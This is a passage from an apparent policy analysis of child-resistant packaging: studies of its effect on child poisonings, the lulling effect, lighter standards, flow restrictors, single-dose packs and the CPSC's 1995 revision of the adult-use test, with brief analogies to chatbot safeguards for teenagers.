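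CPSC staff had published a larger total covering aspirin as well as prescription drugs. In CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), the agency's chairman, Jacqueline Jones-Smith, said that the packaging "may have saved" about 700 children since the early 1970s. A later safety alert, CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, omits the "may have" and puts the reduction at up to 0.88 deaths per million for aspirin and up to 1.27 for prescription drugs. The staff allowed for the overall fall in accidental child deaths, changes in consumption and, for aspirin, a fall in deaths from therapeutic overdose, in which an adult gives a sick child too much. Child-resistant caps cannot prevent those overdose deaths, so counting their decline as a benefit of packaging would have inflated the result.

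Rodgers returned to aspirin in *The effectiveness of child-resistant packaging for aspirin* (2002), using death rates from 1958 to 1990. He again fitted a regression that allowed for consumption and longer-term trends, and estimated that the packaging had cut the aspirin death rate by 34 percent, preventing about 90 deaths from 1973 to 1990. That is about five a year, compared with about 15 under the earlier ceiling of 0.88 per million. The gap shows how much these estimates depend on the model, particularly for aspirin, where there were other reasons for deaths to fall, so the lower figure is safer to use.

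### Viscusi and the lulling effect

By contrast, the economist W. Kip Viscusi studied poisonings, most of which are not fatal, in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He found that the packaging requirement had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning among young children. Meanwhile, poisonings by other painkillers, which did not yet need child-resistant packaging, went up.

Viscusi tested whether the poisoning rate shifted in 1972, after allowing for the existing trend and for sales. Aspirin poisonings showed no shift. Poisonings by other analgesics (painkillers) rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Higher sales explained part of the increase, but 47 percent of it was an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. He concluded that the regulation had on balance been counterproductive, leading to 3,500 additional poisonings a year. The published rates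 give a similar figure. A rise of 0.4 per 1,000 among some 16 million children is about 6,500 poisonings, and 47 percent of that is a little over 3,000. Rounding in the rates could account for the difference.

He explained the pattern by a change in parents' behaviour, which he called the lulling effect. A parent who has a safety cap gains less from putting the bottle on a high shelf, because a child who reaches it will probably fail to open it. Some relaxation is therefore rational. But many parents also overestimate the cap and think of it as childproof. Others find the cap such a nuisance that they leave it off, and then the child faces no barrier at all. (Parents may place the same excessive trust in a chatbot's teen settings.)

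To explain the rise in poisonings by products without safety caps, Viscusi argued that precautions are partly indivisible. A family does not usually lock up some medicines and leave others out. If parents stop locking the cabinet because the aspirin has a safety cap, a child can also get at the painkiller next to it that doesn't have one. Viscusi thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational parents would produce such a large effect, and he attributed most of it to misplaced confidence. He saw a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing agents.

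The idea is plausible, but his data do not establish it. The argument assumes that the caps caused the rise in poisonings by uncapped painkillers. If something else caused it, such as parents becoming more willing to report minor incidents, the same cause would probably have pushed up the aspirin figures too. In that case, aspirin staying on its old trend while poisonings by similar uncapped products rose is what we would expect if the caps worked. The same figures can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the uncapped products are a valid comparison group or the rule itself increased poisonings from them.

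Viscusi recognised part of this problem. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), he repeated the finding for a wider set of products but acknowledged that he could not separate the regulation's contribution from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

Others repeated his claim with less care. *Let the Market Protect Consumer Safety* (Hood, 1990) called the rule a "debacle". The Cato Institute's *Why regulate consumer product safety* suggested that aspirin caps may have increased the number of deaths. Wichita Liberty's blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reprinted Viscusi's conclusion but turned his 3,500 extra poisonings into 3,500 extra child deaths each year. That is impossible, because all the medicines and household chemicals in the CPSC series killed only 73 American children under five in 1980.

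### Whether the two findings conflict

Rodgers counted deaths, while Viscusi's best-known result concerns poisonings, which were far more common. At 1.5 per 1,000, analgesic poisonings alone came to more than 24,000 in 1980, over 300 times the number of deaths from all products. Poisonings could therefore hold steady while deaths fell. For example, the cap might slow a child down enough that they swallowed two tablets instead of twenty before a parent arrived, which would be much less dangerous but still count as a poisoning.

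Viscusi's analgesic figures end in 1980, when the prescription requirement was six years old, while Rodgers had data up to 1992. A test for a shift in 1972 is also poorly suited to detecting the rule's effect, because the change was gradual. Some aspirin bottles had friction caps before the rule, and bottles packed before it stayed in use afterwards.

Rodgers and Viscusi both adjusted for how much of each product people used and tried to adjust for trends that began before the rules. Rodgers also included a measure of long-term safety, which Viscusi's analgesic estimate apparently lacked. But Rodgers's model covers only products that had the new packaging, so it could not detect extra deaths from other products if, for example, caps on prescription drugs had made parents careless with them.

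The CPSC's total is useful here because it includes products with and without safety caps. It fell from 114 deaths in 1975 to 73 in 1980, while Viscusi believed the rule was causing thousands of extra poisonings. The rule may still have caused some additional deaths while other factors lowered the total, but any spillover was too small to reverse the decline.

The conflict is sharper over aspirin poisonings, where Viscusi's finding contradicts an earlier one. In *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* (1979), Clarke and Walton used data from poison control centres and the National Center for Health Statistics to compare the number of aspirin ingestions before the packaging requirement with the number two to three years after it. They estimated that the packaging had reduced ingestions of baby aspirin by 45 to 55 percent and of other aspirin by 40 to 45 percent.

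How much of the drop in ingestions was due to the new caps depends on how fast ingestions were already falling. If they had been falling by 10 percent a year, they would have dropped by 27 percent in three years without any new cap, well short of the drop Clarke and Walton reported. A prior decline of 20 percent a year would explain almost all of it. Scherz's shop trial supports Clarke and Walton, since boxes without the new vial led to about twelve times as many ingestions per box as boxes with it.

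On balance, the packaging very probably prevented deaths. The best estimates for prescription drugs and aspirin together come to about 550 deaths prevented by the early 1990s. Its effect on the number of poisonings is less certain. *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations* (Viscusi and Dalafave, 2022) still describes the performance of safety caps as "counterproductive", although it finds the opposite for lighter safety rules.

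### Child-resistant lighters

In the late 1980s, children under five playing with cigarette lighters started about 5,900 house fires a year in the United States, which killed 170 people a year. Since July 1994, the CPSC has required disposable lighters to resist operation by young children. Manufacturers test the lighters on panels of children the same ages as those used to test packaging, and at least 85 percent of the children must fail to work the lighter. The test lighters contain no fuel and signal when a child succeeds.

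Lighters offer a better test of the lulling effect because researchers looked for it before the rule came into force. In 1990 the manufacturer BIC commissioned a study by Viscusi and Cavallo, who placed child-resistant lighters in 200 homes with young children in New York, Chicago and Memphis. As Viscusi and Dalafave recount, 38 percent of the children could work an ordinary lighter and 5 percent could work the new one. Parents did relax, with their perception of danger from lighters falling by 38 percent, and 48 percent of them expected parents to be less careful about where they left the new lighters. The researchers still predicted that injuries would fall by 50 to 85 percent.

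Two later evaluations support that prediction. *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) used older children as a comparison group because the standard was not designed to stop them. Children under five started 80 of the 113 lighter fires in the CPSC's sample (71 percent) before the standard and 144 of 298 (48 percent) after it. After adjusting for population, the CPSC researchers calculated that the standard had reduced fires started by the younger group by 58 percent. They estimated that it prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998.

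This design accounts for other causes of decline, which Rodgers could only handle with a trend term. Smoke alarms, safer buildings and less smoking should reduce fires started by three-year-olds and six-year-olds by about the same proportion, so they should not change the younger group's share.

Viscusi and Dalafave compared children with adults instead, using emergency-department records from 1990 to 2019. They found that the rule reduced injuries from lighters among children under five by 71 percent, and injuries serious enough for hospital admission by 85 percent. Injuries to older children also fell, by 38 percent more than the trend for adults would predict. If the new lighters protected some older children as well, the comparison by Smith and colleagues understates the benefit. However, Viscusi and Dalafave's 2022 study covers only about four years before the rule. Over that period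 the injury rate for children under five more than tripled, while the rate for adults rose by about 40 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but some of the later fall may have been a return to normal after an unusual peak.

The lighter results show that children can become safer even when parents become less careful. The risk is roughly the chance that a child gets hold of the product multiplied by the chance that the child can then operate it. If the chance that a child can operate a lighter falls from 38 percent to 5 percent, parents would have to let children get hold of lighters more than seven times as often to cancel the benefit.

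The same calculation is less favourable for medicine bottles because an adult has to close the cap after every use, while the lighter in the study by Smith and colleagues needs the same hard push each time. In Scherz's laboratory, 88 percent of the children opened an ordinary screw cap and 4 percent opened the Palm N' Turn. If adults left half of the new caps loose, and a loose cap were as easy to open as an ordinary one, the average chance of opening would be 46 percent. The gain would then disappear if children reached the bottles only about twice as often. This may be why the lulling effect is a more serious objection to caps than to lighters, although the death figures suggest that caps still did more good than harm.

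### The recent trend in emergency visits

Deaths are now too few, and too often involve narcotics, to show much about ordinary household medicines, so emergency-department visits are more informative. Visits by young children who had taken medicine while no adult was watching rose by an average of 5.7 percent a year from 2004 to 2010, according to Pharmacy Times' *Cough and cold remedies emerging trends in unsupervised exposures*. *Pediatric ER Visits for Accidental Medication Poisoning Decline*, which covers the same research, reports that these visits peaked at about 76,000 in 2010 and fell to about 59,000 in 2013. Almost half of the visits from 2010 to 2013 involved prescription pills, tablets or capsules, which had needed child-resistant packaging for more than 35 years.

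More recent figures come from ODPHP, the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion. It tracks visits for medication overdoses per 10,000 children under five:

| Period | Visits per 10,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 25.6 | 19.5–31.7 |
| 2018–19 | 21.3 | 17.2–25.5 |
| 2020–21 | 18.0 | 13.6–22.3 |
| 2022–23 | 24.6 | 17.5–31.7 |

The rate seems to have fallen and then returned almost to where it started, but the intervals overlap so much that neither change is certain. The low point also came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many families avoided hospitals. *Trends in Childhood Poison Exposures and Fatalities* found that medicine exposures reported to poison centres for children up to five also fell, by an average of 3.3 percent a year from 2009 to 2019, but the decline slowed over the decade and had stopped by the end.

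Part of the explanation may be that families now keep different products at home. Melatonin, a sleep aid sold in the United States as a dietary supplement, accounted for 7.1 percent of young children's emergency visits for unsupervised medicine exposures from 2019 to 2022, according to *Notes from the Field*. Federal rules do not require child-resistant packaging for it. In 2023, dietary supplements as a group ranked second among the products in Bragg's estimates of poisoning visits, behind blood pressure drugs and ahead of acetaminophen.

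### The records that made measurement possible

Rodgers could start his prescription series in 1964 and his aspirin series in 1958 because officials were already classifying death certificates by type of poison. Poison control centres had also been reporting cases to a national clearinghouse since well before the 1970 Act. These records, though set up for other purposes, gave researchers the baseline they needed to estimate what would have happened under the old packaging.

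The lighter standard needed more preparation. National fire records showed which fires children had started with lighters, but not the children's ages. From 1985 to 1987, the CPSC therefore asked fire departments to report such fires as they occurred and sent its own staff to find out each child's age. This work ended seven years before the standard took effect, and the sample of 113 fires later became the "before" half of the evaluation by Smith and colleagues.

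Evaluating protective defaults for chatbots would need similar preparation, because death certificates have no code for chatbot conversations and hospitals have no routine reason to ask about them. If a legislature wants to know later whether a default reduced self-harm among teenagers, someone has to start collecting comparable cases before companies turn it on.

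## How adults defeat the packaging, and the second barriers added

Many young children who swallow medicine never have to open a child-resistant cap, because an adult has already bypassed it. In its 1995 rule, the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported a survey of about 3,000 consumers, in which 313 people had left the cap off, 389 had moved the contents to another container, and 232 had replaced the cap with an ordinary one. Difficulty using the package was the reason given by 42 percent of those who left the cap off, 43 percent of those who moved the contents, and 59 percent of those who replaced the cap.

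Many younger adults also had trouble: among 800 people aged 18 to 45, between 22 and 64 percent found the packaging difficult to use, depending on its type, even though these were typical designs that had passed the adult test of the time. The agency responded with an adult test that uses older people. Easier caps can solve only part of the problem, however, because more than half of the people who left caps off or moved the contents did not say difficulty was the reason.

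### Opt-outs and circumvention in the poisoning cases

The CPSC also cited a study of medicines that young children had swallowed. Of these, 17 percent had come in child-resistant packaging but were not properly secured in it when the child got to them, which is circumvention. Another 40 percent had not come in child-resistant packaging. That figure includes lawful opt-outs and probably some products that the rules did not cover. Packages that adults find easier to close would help with the 17 percent, but would help with the 40 percent only if they led people to stop choosing ordinary packaging.

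A second study, of about 2,000 accidental ingestions, found that 18 percent of the reclosable containers had been loose or open beforehand. Among the cases involving toxic drugs, someone had moved the contents in 17 percent, nearly three times the share in which someone had left a child-resistant cap off or loose (about 6 percent). The package was not child-resistant in 18 percent of these cases.

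Neither study shows how much a loose cap raises the risk. That would require knowing how often caps are loose in homes where no child gets into the medicine.

### What callers to five poison centres reported in 2017

The most detailed evidence comes from *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, 2020). From February to September 2017, staff at five poison centres serving Arizona, Florida and Georgia asked callers how a child had got hold of a medicine. The study covered children aged five or under who had taken pills, capsules or other solid medicines, including supplements, while no adult was watching. Of 7,252 eligible callers, 4,496 (62 percent) took part. They answered up to six questions, including whose medicine it was, what container it was in and, if it was not in its closed original container,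 why not. Seventy-two percent of the children were two or younger.

| Where the child found the medicine | Prescription only (1,520 cases) | Over the counter, child-resistant pack required (1,473) | Over the counter, not required (1,346) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original packaging | 42.4% | 71.0% | 79.5% |
| In no container | 34.1% | 18.9% | 11.4% |
| In another container | 17.4% | 6.3% | 4.5% |

In 51.5 percent of the prescription cases, someone had taken the medicine out of its original packaging before the child found it. No cap could have prevented those cases, however well it performed with a child panel. Adults probably contributed to a larger share than this, because the cases involving original packaging include bottles that an adult had left open.

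People took pills out for different reasons, depending on the drug. Pills were loose in 49.3 percent of cases involving medicines for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Nearly half of the ADHD cases involved a medicine meant for another child, such as a sibling. When a child's medicine of any kind was loose, 65 percent of callers said someone had been getting ready to take it. A parent might put a tablet beside an older child's breakfast, and a toddler might reach it first. Opioid painkillers were loose in 42.6 percent of cases. Many patients take these only when they are in pain, so they have less reason to sort them into a weekly organiser.

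Of the diabetes medicines children got into, 33.8 percent came from a substitute container, as did 30.8 percent of the heart and anti-clotting medicines. Across all medicines, two-thirds of the substitute containers were pill organisers and a fifth were sandwich-type bags. Organisers help people who take several drugs a day to remember them, but few meet the child-resistance standard.

Grandparents' medicines accounted for 30.7 percent of the prescription cases, second to parents' at 40.5 percent, but only 7.8 percent of the over-the-counter cases. More than half of the diabetes and heart medicines belonged to grandparents. Grandparents' medicines were much more likely than parents' to be in a substitute container (24.2 percent against 8.5 percent), usually as a memory aid. Only 98 of the 1,520 prescription cases happened in a home other than the child's, so most of the grandparents' pills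 were apparently in the child's own home, and many of the grandparents must have been living there or visiting.

Eight children suffered major effects from drugs including opioids, the sedative clonazepam and the blood-pressure drug clonidine. In six cases the medicine was loose or in a substitute container, and in the other two the container was not recorded.

The study covers only families who called a poison centre, and it probably under-represents serious cases, because callers from hospitals and other healthcare settings were less likely to take part. Embarrassed parents may have said that a loose pill came from the bottle, which would make the 51.5 percent too low. Nobody knows how many pills were in organisers in homes without an accident, so the study cannot measure how much more dangerous an organiser is than a bottle.

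Parents often know the safety advice they do not follow. Safe Kids Worldwide's *Keeping Kids Safe Around Medicine* (2020), which a Johnson & Johnson company supported, reports that nine in ten parents agreed it was important to keep medicine in its original container, but one in three said someone in their household used a pill organiser or bag that a child could easily get into. In another of the group's surveys, nearly half of parents thought child-resistant packaging meant a child could not get at the medicine. This is the misplaced confidence behind Viscusi's lulling effect.

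### Barriers that do not rely on the cap

One response is to make the package easier for adults to close. Richmond, Schwebel and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs*, studied two packs of laundry capsules in people's homes, one of which clicks when fully shut. Most of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, Procter & Gamble. Adults can use the click to check that the pack is shut, but they still have to shut it themselves.

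A second barrier works even if the adult forgets to close the package after taking a dose. A flow restrictor stays in the neck of a medicine bottle when the cap is off, so a child who tips the bottle up gets only a trickle. In a single-dose pack, opening one dose leaves the others sealed. Neither protects a child from medicine the adult has already taken out, such as a pill left on the breakfast table for later.

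### Flow restrictors for liquids

FDA's *Restricted Delivery Systems* (2020), a draft guidance for manufacturers, describes two types of restrictor. An open restrictor has a hole that slows the liquid and does not reseal. A closed restrictor has a valve that opens when an adult inserts a dosing syringe and closes when the syringe comes out.

Researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and elsewhere tested restrictors on 110 children aged three and four at five preschools in spring 2012. According to CDC's registration of the trial, they adapted the official child test. In each of two ten-minute sessions, each child tried to "get everything out" of a bottle of harmless liquid that flowed like medicine. One bottle had one of three restrictor designs and no cap. The other had no restrictor, and its cap was missing or incompletely closed.

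The results appear in *Efficacy of Flow Restrictors in Limiting Access of Liquid Medicines* (2013):

| Bottle | Children who emptied it | Children who removed at least 25 ml |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no restrictor | 25 of 26 (96%), within 2 minutes | 100% |
| Loose child-resistant cap, no restrictor | 68 of 83 (82%), within 2 minutes | 90% |
| No cap, restrictor | 7 of 110 (6%), within 10 minutes | 11% |

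A loose child-resistant cap was not much better than no cap. With a restrictor, no child emptied the bottle in less than six minutes, and the youngest children, aged 36 to 41 months, each removed less than 5 ml. The oldest children were the most successful at removing 25 ml or more.

Because each child tried both kinds of bottle, differences between children cannot easily explain such a large gap. But the children were volunteers from a handful of preschools and were following an adult's instructions. A child at home may stop after a mouthful or, if the syrup is sweet, keep trying for longer. Most children in the poison-centre study were younger than those in the trial, so the trial probably tested the restrictors more severely than everyday use would.

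Evidence from real accidents is weaker. The FDA cites a six-month telephone survey in which poison centres contacted 1,952 parents whose children had got into liquid medicines. Only 528 completed it, and 289 of their cases involved acetaminophen as the sole ingredient. Children who got into bottles without restrictors were an estimated 2.5 times as likely to have swallowed more than 150 mg per kilogram of body weight, the dose above which some poison centres send a child to hospital. The dose estimates are rough because they depended on parents' accounts of spilled and missing syrup.

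The FDA also proposed numerical limits. It noted that most accidental ingestions happen within five minutes, so a restrictor should keep a two-year-old from getting a harmful dose in that time. For acetaminophen, it multiplied 200 mg per kilogram by a body weight of 12 kg to get a limit of 2,400 mg, or 75 ml of syrup at the usual children's strength. The limit for the antihistamine diphenhydramine was 90 mg, or 36 ml. These limits resemble a performance standard, but the guidance is not binding.

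### Why adoption stalled

Daniel Budnitz, a CDC doctor, brought drug companies, regulators and poison experts together in 2008 to discuss safer packaging. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids*, a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, reports that in 2011 the manufacturers promised to put restrictors on infants' and children's acetaminophen. They largely kept that promise, but they made none for other liquids. When ProPublica bought more than 50 children's antihistamines, ibuprofen products and cough and cold medicines from nine brands, none had a restrictor. Some companies used restrictors on plain acetaminophen but not on cough syrup containing the same amount of the drug.

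A basic restrictor cost two or three cents and a resealing one eight to ten. Changing the production line cost more, and one maker of store brands said it had spent over $1 million doing so. Executives also worried that customers would dislike using a syringe, and the industry's trade group wanted better data before going further. An inventor of a resealing restrictor found only one drug company willing to use his design. His general manager said, "Nobody wanted to be the first to do it." A legal requirement would have removed the worry about going first, because every competitor would have had to pay as well.

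Some early restrictors also worked better than others. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit testing organisation, tested the restrictors on 31 products and found that all of them reduced the flow, but the closed type worked better. McNeil, the maker of Tylenol, used the open type, and Walgreens said it chose the same type for its store brand partly to match McNeil's. McNeil had already tried another system and recalled 574,000 bottles of Infants' Tylenol in 2012, after some users pushed the restrictor into the bottle with the syringe.

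Regulators did not require restrictors. FDA officials disagreed in public about whether they had the power to do so. The CPSC could set a standard, but by law it had to begin with voluntary guidelines, and it never started the process. Budnitz took the idea to the standards organisation ASTM International himself in 2013, and a test method existed by 2019. Safe Kids Worldwide's *Safe Dosing* credits Walmart and other pharmacies for supplying restrictors with children's liquid prescriptions.

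Even universal use would leave most of the problem in place. Lovegrove, Weidle and Budnitz report in *Ingestion of Over-the-Counter Liquid Medications* that liquids account for only 15 percent of young children's emergency visits for swallowing medicine.

### Single-dose packs for buprenorphine-naloxone

Buprenorphine-naloxone is a treatment for opioid addiction that can dangerously slow a child's breathing. In 2010–2011 it put more young children in hospital than any other medicine they swallowed by accident. Until late 2010 it came only as tablets in child-resistant bottles. Then the manufacturer introduced film strips that dissolve in the mouth, each in its own child-resistant pouch. Tablets in single-dose packs followed in 2013.

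Budnitz, Lovegrove and colleagues (2016), in *Pediatric Emergency Department Visits for Buprenorphine/Naloxone Ingestion*, compared the years before and after the change, using national samples of hospitals and prescriptions:

| | 2008–2010 | 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Main packaging | 97.6% in multidose bottles | 86.9% in single-dose packs |
| Estimated emergency visits a year, children under six | 1,246 | 799 |
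| Visits per 100,000 prescriptions | 28.2 | 9.8 |

The rate fell by 65 percent. The number of visits fell by only 36 percent because doctors were prescribing far more of the drug. The estimates are based on only 183 actual cases, but a fall this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.011).

The packs' contribution to the fall is less certain. Doctors and pharmacists were giving patients more advice on storage, and young children's visits for all medicines fell by 22 percent from 2010 to 2013. After allowing for a general decline of that size, this drug's rate would still be about 55 percent lower. The move from tablets to film is harder to allow for, because children may find a thin strip less tempting or harder to swallow. For tablets alone, the visit rate fell by only 28 percent between 2008–2011 and 2015–2017, while the share in single-dose packs rose from zero to 38 percent.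 A fall of that size is roughly what effective packs would produce, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

Poison-centre data also suggest that single-dose packs reduce child exposures. Gordon (2018), in *Simple drug packaging change could save toddlers' lives*, reports a study by George Sam Wang and colleagues that found about 21 exposures per 100,000 prescriptions before single-dose packs, nine during the changeover and four afterwards. RADARS System (2020), a drug-surveillance programme, compared areas of the country between 2016 and 2019 and found more child exposures per prescription where multidose bottles were more common. Those areas may differ in other ways, but a nationwide storage campaign could not easily explain the difference between them.

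Some visits continued after the change. Budnitz and colleagues suggest that some patients take only part of a tablet or strip and leave the rest where a child can find it. Cheaper generic tablets in multidose bottles also came on the market in 2013.

### Unit-dose iron, and a court ruling

Iron pills were once a leading cause of fatal poisoning in young children. In the late 1990s the FDA began requiring unit-dose packaging, such as blister packs, for products with at least 30 mg of iron per pill. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that poison-prevention packaging was the CPSC's responsibility. In January 2003 a federal appeals court ruled against the FDA, according to FDA's *Court Decisions and Updates 2003* (2003), and the agency removed the requirement in October. The ruling may help explain why FDA officials were cautious about flow restrictors eight years later.

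The fall in child deaths from iron products is weak evidence that the packs worked. Only one child reportedly died from an iron product between 1998 and 2002, but annual deaths had already fallen from ten in 1991 to two in 1995, before the rule. Many manufacturers had also replaced the sugar coating on their pills with a plainer film around the time the rule came in.

Leonard, Hines and Klein-Schwartz (2020) compared 847 child iron exposures from 2000–2003, when the packs were compulsory, with 3,263 from 2004–2017, after the requirement ended. The share with any sign of severe poisoning fell from 7.2 to 3.8 percent. But Consultant360's *Iron Deficiency* says that manufacturers voluntarily kept using the packs, so the study cannot show what would happen without them.

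Congress has since given the FDA power to require certain packaging for opioids and other drugs with a high risk of abuse.

### How two barriers combine

A simple calculation shows why adding a second barrier can protect children more than getting adults to use the first one more carefully. Suppose 1,000 children each get hold of a bottle of liquid medicine for ten minutes, and adults have left 20 percent of the caps loose. Suppose also that 4 percent of children can open a closed cap, as with Scherz's Palm N' Turn, and that 80 percent can get past a loose one, close to the figure in the restrictor trial. Assume that without a restrictor, any child who gets past the cap empties the bottle.

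Then 32 children get into the 800 closed bottles and 160 get into the 200 loose ones, making 192. If a restrictor stops all but 6 percent of the children who reach it, the number who empty a bottle is

1,000 × P(past the cap) × P(past the restrictor, given past the cap) = 1,000 × 0.192 × 0.06 ≈ 12.

If adults closed every cap but the bottles had no restrictor, 40 children would empty them. In this example, fewer children would do so if adults were careless but the bottles had restrictors.

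The calculation assumes that the restrictor works as well behind a loose cap as behind a closed one. In practice, the two failures may have the same cause. An adult in a hurry might leave the cap loose and also leave the syringe in the valve, holding it open. If that happened with half of the loose caps, about 87 children would empty a bottle:

| Situation | Children out of 1,000 who empty the bottle |
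|---|---|
| 20% of caps loose, no restrictor | 192 |
| All caps closed, no restrictor | 40 |
| 20% of caps loose, restrictor fails independently | 12 |
| 20% of caps loose, restrictor also disabled in half of those cases | 87 |

The second barrier still prevents more than half of the cases, but seven times as many children get through as when failures are independent. Two chatbot safeguards that rely on the same user-entered birthday would have the same weakness, because one false date would defeat both.

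The failures can also be linked because a four-year-old who can open a closed cap is probably better than average at getting liquid past a restrictor. If 25 percent of those children got liquid out, instead of 6 percent, the total would rise only from 12 to about 18, because few children can open a closed cap.

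## Older users and the 1995 change to the test

From 1971 until the late 1990s, only people aged 18 to 45 took part in the official test of whether adults could use a child-resistant package. Each panel had 100 people with no obvious disability, 70 of them women. Each person had five minutes to open the package and, if it was reclosable, to close it again. The package passed if at least 90 succeeded.

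Five minutes is probably much longer than most people will spend trying to open a bottle of painkillers, and someone who struggled for four minutes before opening the package counted as a success. That helps explain why many people in the panel's age range had trouble with packages that had passed. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's 1995 rule, 22 to 64 percent of them found the packages difficult to open, depending on the type, as did 27 to 69 percent of people aged 61 to 75.

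The age limit hid how much harder the packages were for older people to use. In CPSC tests from the 1980s, 95.3 and 92.5 percent of people aged 18 to 45 could use the two hardest packages, which was enough to pass. Among people aged 61 to 75, only about 76 percent could use either one. In another set of CPSC results, up to 44 percent of this older group could not open packages that had passed.

### What older people could open

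The CPSC cited a 1979 survey of 120 older people living outside institutions, in which 60 percent admitted having difficulty with child-resistant medicine containers. The figure was 64 percent for the women, whose average age was 70, and 36 percent for the men, whose average age was 67. *A More Grown-Up Design for Those Child-Proof Caps* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that 76 percent of 526 older people had trouble opening and closing the containers. In a separate Michigan State University survey, a third of the adults who responded said they sometimes broke into medicines with tools such as knives, pliers, saws and hammers.

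Survey figures like these depend heavily on the question asked. A British study found that up to 90 percent of adults aged 20 to 84 struggled with child-resistant packs, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Research reveals scale of child-proof packaging problems* (2004). But in *Self-reported problems in medication self-management in older polymedicated patients in general practice*, only 19 of 102 older patients said they had problems opening packages of any kind.

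Watching people try to open containers is more reliable. Keram and Williams (1988), in *Quantifying the Ease or Difficulty Older Persons Experience in Opening Medication Containers*, found that every participant could open every ordinary container, but there was no child-resistant container that all of them could open. Success varied greatly between child-resistant designs, so some of the difficulty came from poor design and was avoidable.

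Some people who cannot open a package have to depend on someone else. In *Managing Multiple Medications and Their Packaging for Older People in Home Care*, a nurse describes a patient with rheumatoid arthritis who could look after herself in every other way but needed help to press tablets out of a blister pack.

### Twelve years of rule-making

The CPSC published its first notice about changing the test on 19 January 1983. On 5 October 1990 it proposed a panel of 100 people aged 60 to 75, who would have 30 seconds to get to know the package and then one minute to open and close it. Its fallback, according to its 1994 notice, was to keep the younger panel and cut their time to 30 seconds.

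Companies asked for more time to respond, and the CPSC extended the comment period to July 1991. One commenter suggested a five-minute learning period, so that a new design would not fail just because it was unfamiliar. The CPSC paid for tests of this idea on eight kinds of package and found that people opened the second package significantly faster than the first. In March 1994 it proposed the longer learning period and a plan to test up to 400 adults when a package scored close to 90 percent.

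On 5 January 1995 the two commissioners voted for a version of the test that still used people aged 60 to 75. Packaging World's *Elder-Friendly Rules May Eliminate Some Child-Resistant Packages* reported that some companies already used caps that were easier to open, including on the painkillers Bufferin and Aleve.

Then a new industry group, the Coalition for Responsible Packaging, circulated objections that nobody had raised in the previous twelve years. On 9 February the CPSC delayed publication to consider them, and on 16 March it heard nine speakers. On 15 June it voted for a revised rule with two concessions. Panel members would be aged 50 to 70, and 100 people would be enough for every package. The coalition endorsed this version, and the CPSC published it on 21 July 1995.

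The new adult test took effect in July 1996, but an 18-month exemption gave companies until 21 January 1998 to comply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the same deadline for pesticides in its *Changes to Child-Resistant Packaging (CRP) Testing Requirements* (1996).

Lowering the panel's age probably did little harm. In the 1980s tests, the two hardest packages scored 79.8 and 76.8 percent with people aged 51 to 70, so they would have failed with the younger panel too. Every package in those tests either passed with both older groups or failed with both, though the CPSC accepted that a borderline design could get different results from the two groups.

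### The adult test since 1998

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 100 people aged 18–45 | 25 aged 50–54, 25 aged 55–59 and 50 aged 60–70 |
| Women | 70% | 70% |
| Time | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, then 1 minute with a second, identical package |
| Pass mark | 90% | 90% |

Each person takes the test alone, with only the printed instructions a customer would get. The person has five minutes to read the instructions, open the package and close it. The tester then hands over an identical package, and the person has one minute to open and properly close it. To count as a success, someone must open the first package in time and both open and close the second. The tester does not mention the time limits, because the CPSC thought knowing them might make people anxious.

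Anyone who cannot open the first package gets two ordinary ones, a snap cap and a screw cap, with a minute for each. If they cannot open and close both, the tester replaces them on the panel. Otherwise, they count as a failure in the results. One commenter wanted to drop people who gave up within two minutes, but the CPSC refused, since people who give up in a test probably do so at home too.

The CPSC kept the panel 70 percent female because women still did most of the child care and, on average, had less strength.

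The younger panel still tests packaging for products that need a metal container with a metal closure or that must come as aerosols. A company cannot claim the metal exception just because it prefers metal. If anyone has already sold the same product with a non-metal container or closure, the CPSC presumes that the product does not need both to be metal.

Dropping the plan for up to 400 adults made the result less certain for borderline packages. If results are treated as independent, which is reasonable because people take the test alone, a package that 90 percent of such adults can use has a 58 percent chance of passing. The chance is 99 percent if 95 percent can use the package, 10 percent if 85 percent can, and under 1 percent if 80 percent can. The single panel is therefore good enough to remove the worst designs, which was the CPSC's main aim.

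### Whether older people are "normal adults"

The 1970 Act's opt-outs are meant for "elderly or handicapped persons". The coalition argued that the Act therefore treats older people as separate from the "normal adults" who must be able to use the packages without difficulty, so the CPSC could not put older people on the panel.

The CPSC replied that the opt-out is for people who cannot use the packages, and that most older people can use them. It quoted the Senate committee's report on the Act, which defined normal adults as "the broad range of the adult population" without handicaps that hinder their use of the packaging.

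The Act's history also supports the CPSC. The House of Representatives wanted to require child-resistant packaging for only one size of each product, intended for homes with young children, because 75 percent of households had no child between one and five. The Senate wanted it for nearly all sizes, since children are also poisoned outside their own homes. Congress chose the Senate's version, which meant people of every age would buy these packages.

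One commenter proposed that if older people had to take part in the test, the tester should first remove those who could not open the package. The CPSC pointed out that every package would then score 100 percent.

The CPSC's most persuasive argument was that the old test failed even by the industry's definition, because so many people under 45 found the packages difficult to open. The CPSC wanted a result that others could check, so it didn't ask panel members for their opinion. It reasoned that if most people aged 50 to 70 can open a package within a minute, younger adults should find it easy.

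### Convenience or safety

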